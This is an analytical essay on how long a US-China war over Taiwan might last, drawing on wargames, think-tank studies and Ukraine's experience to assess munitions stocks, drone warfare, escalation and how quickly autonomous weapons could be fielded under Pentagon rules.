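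The slowest items on this list especially affect the opening weeks. In the 2023 game, about 90 percent of the aircraft that the United States and its allies lost were on the ground, where Chinese missiles hit them at crowded bases. Patriot and THAAD interceptors protect such bases, so with fewer interceptors the United States could lose more aircraft in the first days than in the game, before its bombers and submarines had completed their attacks. The shortage would also last through 2027, the year by which China has said its military should be able to take Taiwan. Experts regard that date as more of an aspiration than a deadline, according to an Associated Press report that PBS carried.

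American officials disagree about how serious the munitions problem is. One told reporters that the country had "no shortage of munitions", while others reportedly doubted that it could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan in the near term. The second view fits the published numbers better. Jones argues that well before the Iran war, American stocks were already too small for a long war with China. Cancian and Park see one consolation for Washington, because China has watched American forces fight skilfully and has not fought a war itself since 1979.

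Depleted missile stocks make a quick Chinese success more plausible than it was in 2023, but they do not guarantee a short war. China would run low too, and both sides could keep fighting with worse missiles after firing their best ones.

### Filling the strait with drones

US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would run the war, has a concept called Hellscape for stopping an invasion before it becomes a fait accompli. Huge numbers of unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles would find ships, lay mines, jam radars and attack the landing force as it crossed. Many would be cheap enough to lose. The LUCAS attack drone costs about $35,000, compared with roughly $3 million for a Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile.

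Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, said he wanted to "make their lives utterly miserable for a month" and so gain time for everything else. On this account, the drones are meant to prevent China from winning a short war. They would hold the strait while bombers, submarines and ships arrive from elsewhere, and the fighting after that could be long. CSIS, which reports Paparo's remark, considers the drone plan, known as Hellscape, a useful starting point but too short on detail to guide what the Pentagon buys.

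The concept is attractive in light of the wargame, in which Chinese landing ships had to wait off known beaches, within range of fairly small weapons launched from the island. Taiwan has only about a dozen beaches suitable for a landing. Drones that need no runway would also be easier to hide from the opening bombardment than fighter aircraft.

Hellscape depends heavily on what is already in place on the first day. Ideally the drones would start from Taiwan, and in the wargame almost nothing could reach Taiwan once the war had begun. No cargo ship got through the Chinese cordon, and when one American team tried to fly in an army brigade, it lost two of the three battalions in the air. Drones still in the United States when the war began would therefore be of little use to Taiwanese soldiers in the first days. The undelivered American weapons include Altius drones, the kind Hellscape needs.

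The number of drones needed is also daunting. Jones points out that Russia and Ukraine each use hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and he thinks the United States and Taiwan would need to produce hundreds of thousands or more. Ukraine may be a loose guide, because most of its drones attack soldiers and vehicles along a land front of more than 1,000 km, while an invasion fleet would have a few hundred important targets. But many drones would miss, fail or hit decoys, so the defenders would still need a large number.

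The software and the rules would also have to be in place on the first day. Jones wants unmanned boats and underwater vehicles that keep working when an enemy jams their communications and satellite navigation, and he expects AI-enabled drones to be useful under heavy jamming. If the drone launched from Taiwan's west coast loses its link before an operator has picked a ship, it is wasted unless it can choose one itself. In the most likely runs of the game, it was usually clear by day ten whether the landing would succeed, which leaves almost no time to add that ability during the war. This is the best evidence so far of pressure before a war to delegate decisions to AI, and it applies to a narrow task, attacking military ships in a known stretch of water.

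### After a failed landing

If the landing failed in ten days, as it did in two of the most likely runs, China would have lost almost all its large amphibious ships, and about 30,000 of its soldiers would be stranded on the island. Rebuilding that fleet would take years, so China could not seize Taiwan by landing there during the rest of a war of ordinary length.

China's government, its factories and most of its army would still be intact, and its constitution calls unification a sacred duty. China could keep firing missiles, try to blockade the island, or attack American ships and bases elsewhere. Cancian and colleagues think the main challenge for the United States would then be to find terms for stopping the fighting. They warn that the war could drag on for months or years, perhaps with ceasefires in between, and they called their study *The First Battle* because opening battles rarely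 end a conflict. Their game did not cover nuclear escalation, which could end the war abruptly or make it much worse.

In Greitens and colleagues' major-war scenario, China withdraws from Taiwan after several months of heavy fighting and about 100,000 losses, but keeps Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small islands close to its coast that Taiwan controls today. They made up this scenario to estimate what China would lose in a defeat, so it isn't evidence of how long the war would last. But it shows that even a clear defeat on the beaches could leave China holding Taiwanese territory that the two governments could still fight over.

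A successful invasion would come closer to settling the war. When Taiwan fought alone in the CSIS game, China had 165 battalions on the island by the time Taipei fell, and the government the United States would have been defending was gone. An American president could still reject the result and try to cut off China's trade by sea. But to retake the island, American forces would have to land against a garrison more than five times the size of the force China failed to supply in the game's most likely runs.

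## What would make a war over Taiwan last for years?

Suppose that a month into the war, China's landing has failed or stalled on a strip of coast. Both governments have lost ships, aircraft and thousands of people, and have fired most of their best missiles. Several American analysts expect them to keep fighting, even though both might well prefer to stop.

### Running out of missiles

Andrew Metrick gives four reasons a war over Taiwan could last for years in *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2023), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He considers a force exhausted when it has used up its offensive weapons and can no longer mount large attacks. It then needs sanctuary, meaning enough freedom from attack to rebuild. Metrick calls a war protracted after at least one round of exhaustion and recovery. He sets no number of days because a war with a series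 of bloody battles would reach that point sooner than a cautious one.

American and Chinese plans both rely on long-range precision weapons to cripple the other side early. Metrick thinks these weapons let each country hurt the other badly but not defeat it outright. Both would therefore use up their stocks in the opening phase without winning. With no missiles left, neither could bomb the factories making the other's replacements. Cyberattacks and economic pressure could slow the rebuilding, but Metrick doesn't think they could stop it. After a lull to rebuild, both sides could attack again.

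The war with Iran suggests how quickly missiles could run out. In its first 39 days, the United States fired about 28 JASSM missiles a day. At that rate, a year's worth of the Air Force's earlier orders would last less than 18 days.

The argument depends on both sides running out of missiles at about the same time. If China still had a few hundred cruise missiles when American launchers were empty, it could keep hitting bases in Japan and Guam, and the forces there would have nowhere safe. This is a real possibility, since China finished the stalemated runs of the 2023 CSIS wargame with a third of its long-range cruise missiles.

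Metrick also argues that nuclear weapons and politics would help prolong the war. Both sides would leave some targets alone for fear of nuclear war, but each would also take risks to avoid seeming likely to back down. The fighting would probably continue after it had stopped serving either side's aims. Attacks on satellites and networks, together with propaganda, could mislead leaders and the public about how the war was going, and a government that wrongly thinks it is winning has little reason to make concessions.

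Metrick calls a protracted war "increasingly likely", but he lists how likely it is among the questions planners still have to answer. He describes the study as a first step that isn't precise enough to give specifics. He bases his view on military doctrine, past failures to win quickly, and Russia's experience in Ukraine. This evidence is more useful for explaining how a war could become long than for estimating how often that would happen.

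### The second month

Jerad Harper of the US Army War College expects less of a lull. He wrote the opening chapter of *The 2024 Carlisle Conference on the PLA* (2026), Joshua Arostegui's edited volume on long wars against China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Harper led a project in which 11 students and seven staff worked out what the United States and its allies would run short of, and when.

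| Time since the war began | What Harper expects |
|---|---|
| First two weeks | The allies use up the precision weapons already in the region |
| Weeks three and four | They use up the rest of their stocks, flown in from elsewhere, and lose more ships and aircraft |
| About day 30–45 to month six | Most US ground forces arrive, but with few ships, aircraft and missiles to support them |
| After month six | New factories begin to deliver, and trained conscripts arrive from about the end of the first year |

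Harper thinks that forces without long-range missiles would have to move closer to the enemy, so casualties would rise after the missiles ran out. He allows for a short pause during the first month, after which major combat resumes. Metrick expects the same shortage to cause the fighting to ease. They could both be right if a few bloody weeks at close range came before the lull. The difference matters to a government that hopes to change its weapons and rules during the war, because a quiet half-year would be a much better time to do that than a half-year of heavy losses.

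Harper counts a war as protracted from about the sixth week. A four-month war would meet his definition, although it would be shorter than the median war since 1823. So military writers who predict a "protracted" war may not mean one that lasts for years.

Many of the senior leaders his team interviewed found it hard to imagine fighting beyond the first couple of weeks, so the team wrote three scenarios to get past that point. It did not set out to show that the war would last. In the first scenario, the landing fails and China keeps trying. In the second, China holds part of Taiwan but cannot defeat the forces defending the rest. In the third, China takes the whole island and the United States fights on.

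Harper is most doubtful about the last scenario. He argues that during the first six months the United States would depend on weapons from countries outside the war, much as Ukraine does now, and that those countries would have little reason to keep supplying a war for an island that had already fallen. If he is right, the settling time could be a few weeks even if some fighting continued long afterwards.

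### Why neither government might give way

In 2017 the political scientist Joshua Rovner traced long wars to technology, geography and domestic politics, and all three causes closely fit a war over Taiwan. Weapons that can disable an enemy's sensors and communications encourage both China and the United States to expect a quick win. If that fails, China can fall back to the land and the United States to the sea, where each is strongest and the other cannot easily follow. By then both governments will have told their people that the cause is vital, which makes it hard to compromise.

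Xi Jinping may find it hardest of all to end a war he is losing. Greitens (2025) notes in *Pathways to Protraction* that he has tied unification with Taiwan to his promise of "national rejuvenation" by 2049, and that a failed attempt could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. He would have a reason to "gamble for resurrection". If ending the war now meant certain ruin for him, he would do better to keep fighting even with a one in ten chance of success, although that might be terrible for China. In *How War in Taiwan Ends*, Joel Wuthnow, an expert on the Chinese military, sees no scenario in which Beijing fails to take the island and then gives up on force.

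About half of the great-power wars since the Industrial Revolution ended within a year. The same essay quotes the political scientist Michael Beckley as saying that nearly all of them became protracted, which is too strong. But the losers in the short wars could accept what they gave up, and Xi may not see Taiwan as a loss he could accept.

Greitens also expects the kind of fighting to change, perhaps more than once. If a landing failed, China's natural fallback would be a blockade, which a 2006 Chinese military textbook describes as a large, long-term operation. The blockade might also fail, leaving China in need of another plan. At each stage, officials may hide bad news from Xi, as they sometimes do in domestic crises. War aims also tend to grow as leaders ask for more sacrifices.

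How the war starts would affect who is still fighting a year later. Greitens points out that it could begin over islands that Japan controls, a Philippine outpost in the South China Sea, or one of Taiwan's small outlying islands. China would also have to decide whether to attack American bases in Japan. If it spared them, Japan might only keep a supply route open. Attacking them would improve China's chances in the first month by destroying many American aircraft on the ground, but it would probably bring Japan into the war at once, which would worsen China's chances in a war lasting years.

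Greitens lists questions for planners and wants them to estimate how likely each route is, but she gives no estimates herself.

### Two long wars that RAND imagined

RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* (2025) contains nine scenarios, ranging from proxy wars to direct conflict between the United States and China. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, uses them to explore the hypothesis that such a war could plausibly last longer than planners assume. Liao Ming-hui, an economic researcher in Taiwan, describes the two scenarios that concern Taiwan in a Taipei Times article (2025).

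In one scenario, China blockades Taiwan and then lands troops. The United States intervenes, both sides suffer catastrophic losses, and neither can win. The American president orders symbolic attacks on Chinese territory to show resolve, and China responds by attacking the United States. With too few weapons left to defeat each other's forces, both governments attack infrastructure and cultural monuments, hoping the other will give in first. Neither uses nuclear weapons.

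In the other scenario, China blockades Taiwan by air and sea, without landing troops, to force it to accept unification. The United States flies in supplies in an airlift larger than the Berlin airlift of 1948, and the allies stop oil shipments into the South China Sea. China and the United States then wear each other down slowly, with little shooting, and the outcome depends on how long Taiwan's supplies and everyone's patience last.

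Both scenarios need a good deal of restraint. In the blockade, Chinese pilots have to let hundreds of transport aircraft through, or at least shoot down too few to start a larger war. After the failed landing, two governments bombing each other's cities have to refrain from using nuclear weapons. Neither is impossible, and the Soviet Union did let the Berlin airlift through. The scenarios test only plausibility, though, and a forecaster would find it hard to say how often the restraint would hold.

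### What Chinese planners expect

Chinese military writing mostly treats a long war as something to avoid. Greitens reports that the main textbooks explain why a long war would be a bad idea but say little about how to win one. A search for the Chinese term for protracted war leads mainly to "On Protracted War", a speech Mao Zedong gave in 1938 after ten months of retreat from the Japanese army. Mao thought a weaker side could win by surviving an initial defensive phase, holding out through a stalemate and only then attacking.

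Xi has encouraged the party to study its history again, including Mao's ideas. In the War College volume, Daniel Rice finds that Chinese authors now apply the idea of protracted war to much more than fighting. Another contributor, Roderick Lee, wrote a notional Chinese war plan with Mao's three phases, in which China first seizes Taiwan, then pushes into the western Pacific during the stalemate, and finally goes on the offensive. Lee wrote it to test whether Chinese headquarters could manage a war that large, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

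China appears to be preparing for a longer war than its textbooks recommend. Xi has told officials to get ready for "extreme situations", and some of the resulting policies seem meant to withstand sanctions or the loss of seaborne trade. According to Task & Purpose's *Inside China’s plans for ‘national total war,’ according to the Pentagon*, the Pentagon now describes China's strategy as "national total war", in which the state would put civilian industry, technology and transport at the military's service. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) describes a concept that Chinese military researchers published in March 2025 for capturing Taipei rapidly by cutting off outside help and breaking residents' will to resist. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga see the concept as part of the same strategy. So Beijing may be hoping for a short war while also preparing for a long one.

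American experts disagree about how far China has prepared for a long war. In the War College volume, the foreword describes China as preparing for a protracted war, but Harper writes that neither side is. The contributors who looked at supplies found real improvement, but also persistent problems with medical care and equipment repair.

Montgomery and Ouellet (2024), in *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War*, argue that the United States is still preparing for a decisive battle, and that pursuing a short war could leave it weaker in a long one.

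### Who would rebuild first

If exhaustion produces a pause, the side that rearms first decides when the pause ends. China looks better placed to rearm first. Harper expects it to start with more missiles, ships and people, and its shipyards far outproduce those of the United States and its allies, especially if South Korea stays out. It could replace escorts and transports while the US Navy was still repairing damaged ships.

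American factories are slow to build up missile stocks. Even after stocks recover from the war with Iran, they are expected to take several more years to reach the level war planners want, according to a CSIS analysis that PBS reported in 2026. This is partly because of bottlenecks among suppliers, according to another CSIS report described in Stars and Stripes (2026). Little seems to have changed since 2024, when a CSIS brief reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that American defence companies were still working at a peacetime pace while China's were speeding up.

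Planners hope to close the gap with a "surge", a temporary increase in production that stops short of mobilising the whole economy. The war in Ukraine tested this approach, and an article in War on the Rocks concludes from the mixed results that improvised measures cannot be expected to work immediately. According to CSIS's *Strengthening Surge Capacity* (2026), the United States "severely struggles" to raise production when it needs to.

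Cheaper weapons might be faster to produce in large numbers. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Ammo*, think the United States now lacks both the weapons to counter China's arsenal and the industry to build them at scale. They propose buying large numbers of simpler guided weapons that commercial factories can make, an approach the Council on Foreign Relations calls "precise mass". They think production could reach a useful scale within two years. That is fast for a missile programme, but too slow to help a country that started after a war began and lost within six months.

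China's main weakness is fuel. It relies heavily on oil and other resources that arrive by sea, and Harper doubts that railways from Russia could replace the tankers. Fighting in the western Pacific would raise the price of shipping insurance, which would keep many tankers away even if nobody attacked them. Harper therefore thinks the first six months would be the most dangerous for the United States and its allies, and that if they got through that period they would have considerable power to wear China down. The evidence on American missile production gives some reason to doubt this judgement.

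The war could also be shorter if one side rebuilt its arsenal much faster than the other. If China had a thousand new missiles before the United States had a hundred, it could attack again while American forces in Asia were still short of interceptors, and Washington might settle. The war is most likely to last for years if both sides rebuild at a similar pace, or if they have different strengths, such as China's factories and America's control of distant sea routes.

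### What could end the war sooner

Taiwan might give in under a blockade, which could exhaust its fuel long before American factories delivered anything. Once its government accepted Chinese terms, the United States would have nobody to defend. Taiwan could delay this by storing more fuel and protecting its power stations. Cancian and colleagues ran a blockade wargame 26 times and ended their study, reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025), with proposals for coping with a blockade, which suggests they don't think collapse is inevitable. Surrender still seems the most likely way for a long war to end early, because it depends on the supplies and morale of one island.

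Americans might also lose patience. In polls Greitens cites, 74 percent supported flying supplies to Taiwan in the event of a conflict, 72 percent supported sanctions and 59 percent supported sending arms. Only 37 percent would use the navy to break a blockade, and 36 percent would send troops to defend the island. People often rally behind a government that has just been attacked, but heavy early losses could have the opposite effect. RAND's blockade scenario relies on the measures with broad support, so the public might tolerate a slow contest for years but refuse to continue a bloody one.

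Harper argues that any war between two nuclear powers would almost certainly end in a negotiated settlement, since neither could force the other to surrender as Japan did in 1945. The timing is harder to predict. In *War with China*, a 2016 RAND study, Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola urged leaders to prepare, before any war began, ways of talking to each other and ending the fighting. Such channels would help two governments that wanted to stop, but they would help less if a Chinese leader had stirred up nationalist anger to keep the public behind the war, which Greitens thinks would leave him less room to compromise.

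Nuclear weapons could shorten the war, but they probably lengthen it as long as neither side uses them. Some Chinese missile units and command posts may serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an American strike on them could look like an attempt to disarm China. RAND researchers therefore advise careful use of long-range strikes, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* explains. But China needs some of the targets that are safest to leave alone for the conventional war, and it can keep fighting if its missile bases survive. Rovner calls this a "sobering tradeoff", in which efforts to avoid a nuclear catastrophe make a long and gruelling war more likely. Beijing could also fight harder with its other weapons if it is confident that nobody will use nuclear ones.

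The superpowers also faced the possibility of a long war during the Cold War. According to Andrew Krepinevich's study for CNAS (2020), successive American governments tried to convince the Soviet Union that the United States could fight a long conventional war, even though both countries had large nuclear arsenals.

A government that was losing, or that wanted to keep a narrow lead, might still use a few nuclear weapons to force an end to the war. CNAS (2024) explored this in two exercises. Both assumed that China would try it, so the results cannot show how likely it is. In one exercise, "Spike the Ball", China was slightly ahead when it used the weapons. Participants saw nuclear strikes on American allies as the main turning points, since an ally that had just lost a city or a base might leave the war or demand retaliation.

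The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, concluded from its own exercise that a war over Taiwan would create strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the American-led side. It added that the United States and China could keep the nuclear fighting from escalating to attacks on each other's homelands, and that this fighting could itself prove "indecisive and protracted". These conclusions rest on one exercise and the discussion that followed, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

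## How quickly can autonomy be added after a war has begun?

Lead time here means the time a state needs, once a war has begun, to field in useful numbers an autonomous capability that it did not build or allow beforehand. A state that keeps people in control in peacetime is betting that its lead time would be short enough to matter. In the most likely runs of the CSIS wargame, it was usually clear by day ten whether China's landing would succeed. If the war went on, new factories would start delivering after about six months, on Harper's estimate.

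The sea drone in the earlier example from Taiwan's west coast is wasted if it loses its radio link before an operator has picked a ship. Before it can pick one itself, a government has to permit that, and engineers have to write and test the software, including a recognition model that can tell a landing ship from a ferry. The drone needs a camera and a computer good enough to run the model. Crews have to learn new tactics, and factories have to make thousands of drones. Much of this can happen at the same time, but the lead time is at least as long as the slowest step.

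### Getting permission

American rules on autonomous weapons are looser than some American officers believe. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites this as an example of a common misreading. The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can do by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

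The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds a senior review for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator.

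A missile or drone that homes in on a target a person has picked is exempt from senior review, as are supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. An American sea drone would need no special approval to follow a ship its operator had marked, but it would need both reviews if it found and chose the ship itself. An approved weapon also needs a new review if changes to its software, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally alter it, and war tends to require such changes.

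The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need", so on paper one official could remove the main obstacle in a day. Congress has since asked to be told of such waivers, under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

It is hard to know how long the review takes without a waiver. Pentagon officials did not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it, and a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. The closest published figures are targets for weapons that shoot down drones. Approvals had been slow, so a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 set a target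 of 10 days for these weapons' legal reviews and aimed to cut approvals for connecting tested systems to military networks to days or weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 rules apparently still apply. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the testing rules into law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* explains. A deputy secretary can waive a directive far more easily than a statute, so this could make permission slower to get in a war, depending on the exceptions Congress included.

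A government may also need its suppliers to agree. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or switch off an AI system that troops depend on. A drone that recognises ships doesn't need a large language model, so this dispute matters more for planning software at headquarters than for weapons like the sea drone.

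Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could already run with full autonomy and remain semi-autonomous only because of policy. Making them fully autonomous could take as little as a phone call and a change to a software setting. All of this concerns American forces, though. A Taiwanese crew would follow Taiwan's rules, and what Chinese commanders may authorise in a crisis is mostly secret.

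### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The best evidence on the other layers comes from Ukraine, where engineers have been trying to add autonomy to cheap drones that face heavy jamming since the first year of the full-scale war.

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that costs roughly $400 to $500. Its pilot wears goggles and steers by live video. The last few hundred metres are the hardest, because hills and buildings start to block the radio signal as the drone descends, and any jammer on the target interferes most at close range. The pilot often loses the video just before impact, and the drone misses.

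Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, with or without a signal. The pilot still chooses the target and delegates only the last few seconds of steering.

Small teams were testing AI guidance for drones in 2023. In October 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, told Reuters that pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, while drones with AI guidance could reach about 80 percent. Kateryna Bondar reported similar figures in a 2025 study for CSIS, with hit rates rising from 10–20 percent under manual control to 70–80 percent with AI guidance.

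If these numbers are right, terminal guidance is well worth its price. At a 15 percent hit rate an army needs about seven drones per hit, and at 75 percent it needs between one and two. Ukrainian makers have quoted prices of around $100 for the simplest modules. The German-American company Auterion sells a more capable kit, and its 2025 contract to send 33,000 of them to Ukraine for about $50 million works out at about $1,500 each. Even at that price, an army would spend less per hit.

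Yet more than two years into the war, few of Ukraine's drones were equipped with AI. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-equipped drones among the close to two million Ukraine bought for 2024, or about half a percent. Ukraine planned to buy around four million drones in 2025, so the 33,000 Auterion kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. If other makers together supplied five times as many, the share would have been about one in twenty.

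Such a cheap improvement should have spread much faster if it raised hit rates fivefold. The published rates are probably too high, which would explain part of the slow spread. They come from officials and developers with something to promote, and nobody seems to have run a controlled trial in which the same pilots flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. Early versions also lost track of targets that moved behind trees or looked like their background, and could lock on only from short range. Supply must also have slowed adoption, because each module needs a processor and each drone model needs its own integration work.

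*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes one of the more advanced systems, the Bumblebee, a drone funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that uses AI to fly the final attack. Ukrainian forces began using it by early 2025. It had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring and has flown thousands since. A Russian technical report on captured Bumblebees praised their components and warned that the technology would prove effective. But Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so Bumblebee flights are a tiny fraction of the total.

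Russia took a similar path with the Lancet, a larger attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Ruzic cites a Russian claim that the Lancet hit its targets 77.7 percent of the time by mid-2024. Such counts rely heavily on published strike videos, and units rarely publish their misses, so the true rate is surely lower. Ruzic also writes that Russia's target-selection algorithms run without meaningful human review. The strike he describes in most detail doesn't show this, because reconnaissance drones had found the target, a German-made anti-aircraft gun, and sent its coordinates before a Lancet destroyed it in January 2026.

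### The autonomy that did not arrive

In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were the logical next step and that he saw great potential for them within six months. That autumn a Ukrainian company, Saker, said its drones had already attacked on their own in small numbers, though nobody outside the company confirmed it. Nearly four years after Fedorov's forecast, it has not been fulfilled. According to Ruzic, Fedorov, now defence minister, describes robots doing all the fighting, with no people left in the zone between the armies, as the endpoint of the current changes.

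Several things held full autonomy back. A drone that looks for its own targets has to tell a Russian vehicle from a Ukrainian one when both armies use many of the same Soviet models and cover them with netting, and a mistake can kill soldiers on its own side. There were also plenty of good pilots. Russia found another way around jamming as well. From 2024 it fielded drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio, and Ukraine soon copied them. These drones are slower and can carry less, but their use spread quickly, and a person steers them until impact.

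Jamming should have created the strongest pressure to delegate decisions to AI, but controlling drones by cable partly relieved it. In a war over Taiwan, a small drone couldn't carry enough cable to cross the 130 km strait, but a crew on the island could reach ships unloading 10 or 20 km off the beach.

### How long a new version works

Any advantage from software is temporary, because the enemy adapts too. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional subcommittee that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. By his figures, his main example, the satellite-guided American artillery shell Excalibur, hit its targets 70 percent of the time at first but only 6 percent of the time six weeks later, because Russian units had learned to jam its satellite signal.

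An army at war has to keep changing its weapons just to match its enemy. Ruzic finds that the engineers behind Russia's Lancet drone respond within weeks when operators report a problem such as too little range. In Ukraine, developers work close to the units and send out updates under fire. Ruzic estimates that America's adversaries adapt in cycles of six to 18 months, compared with five to ten years for a typical Western defence programme.

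Terminal guidance has stayed effective longer than Excalibur did. Once the drone has locked on, it has no signal to jam, so defenders have had to cut the link earlier, before the pilot can mark a target, or use nets, smoke and shotguns. This makes terminal guidance a good candidate for adding during a war, since its benefit lasts longer than two weeks. It is also the kind of autonomy that leaves the fewest decisions to the machine.

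These figures describe armies that were already set up for fast updates. An army that isn't will struggle, however capable its programmers are. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it went into use. Without monitoring, engineers won't learn that the enemy has found a countermeasure until crews complain.

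AI can now write much of the code for an update, which should save time, but testing is harder to shorten. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and AI-written code must go through much the same tests as code that people write. Directive 3000.09 separately requires new testing after changes to an autonomous weapon, to check that its safety features still work.

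### Wartime data

Recognition models learn from labelled pictures, and wars supply more of these than peacetime exercises can. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored two million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. Engineers can train a new model on such data in days or weeks. Collecting the two million hours took almost three years, but a useful first model needed far less footage.

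A state defending Taiwan would find China's large amphibious ships easier to recognise, because they are hard to confuse with anything else and there are fewer than 100 of them. Peacetime photographs would provide much of the data a model needs. Civilian ferries would be harder, because the Chinese military has practised using them to carry troops and vehicles. Even a model that recognises ship types perfectly can't distinguish a ferry full of soldiers from one full of passengers. The drone, or the person who sends it, also needs information about where the ship came from and where it is going.

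No real images of an invasion fleet under fire, with its smoke and decoys, would exist until the invasion began. Images taken by drones without a data link would be lost with the drones.

### Prewar weapons under real jamming

Several Western systems that had looked good in peacetime failed when first exposed to Russian jamming. American officials admitted in 2024 that the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb had not worked in Ukraine. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said that Ukrainian troops would try a weapon like that three times and then throw it aside. The makers improved its resistance to jamming, and Reuters reported in March 2025 that new deliveries were about to start. The repair took about a year, even though Boeing and Saab had built the weapon by joining an existing rocket to an existing glide bomb.

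Small drones had the same trouble. Skydio, the leading American maker, sent Ukraine hundreds of X2D drones, which it had built to a US Army requirement. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, later admitted to the Wall Street Journal that the X2D had not been a success on the front line, where jamming cut its link. Skydio repeatedly sent staff to Ukraine and released a new model, the X10, in September 2023, about 19 months after the invasion began.

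The same newspaper reported in late 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril, which makes them, replied that failures are a normal part of development. That is probably true, and Ukraine gave the company a chance to learn from them. But Taiwan has ordered Altius drones for the first days of an invasion, when there would be no time to fix such faults.

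Peacetime work is still useful. Patriot interceptors, a prewar design, shot down Russian hypersonic missiles over Kyiv in 2023, and Ruzic notes that each of these engagements gives engineers data to improve the system. Skydio had the staff and factory to build a second drone because it had built the first. The failures suggest that a weapon that has never faced a determined jammer needs about a year of corrections, and that an army can make many of them before its own war if an ally is already fighting one. Ruzic recommends doing this through permanent agreements under which American engineers test prototypes in Ukraine, with ethics boards that decide in 72 hours.

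### What Replicator delivered

The United States has tried to add autonomy quickly in peacetime. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a program to field autonomous systems "at scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. The aim was to keep pace with China. Bajak reported at the time that Replicator would force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons.

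The programme's first systems reached the Pacific in May 2024, nine months after the announcement, but these were existing products such as the Switchblade 600 attack drone. By the deadline the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the drones were unreliable and others too expensive or too slow to make. Officials had also struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of drones from different companies to find and attack targets together, which was central to the programme.

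Replicator missed its two-year target by a wide margin, although the United States was not at war and had a strong software industry and about $1 billion for the program. Ruzic presents it as proof that American institutions can field weapons in 18 to 24 months, but that describes its schedule better than its result. Some of the shortfall came from peacetime habits that a war would end, such as annual budgets, but the integration problem would remain.

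Hegseth has since put unmanned systems under a single portfolio manager, in 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), and he plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that should reach initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the memo that Vincent obtained, the project's leaders had until 4 December 2026 to direct the services on career fields for robotics, so the Pentagon was still working out career paths for drone specialists more than three years after Replicator began.

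### Rosen's generation

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argues that peacetime military innovation takes about a generation, usually 15 or 20 years, because a new way of fighting takes hold when enough of the officers who practise it have been promoted to command. The US Navy started building a career path for aviators in the 1920s, and those men commanded the carriers of the Second World War.

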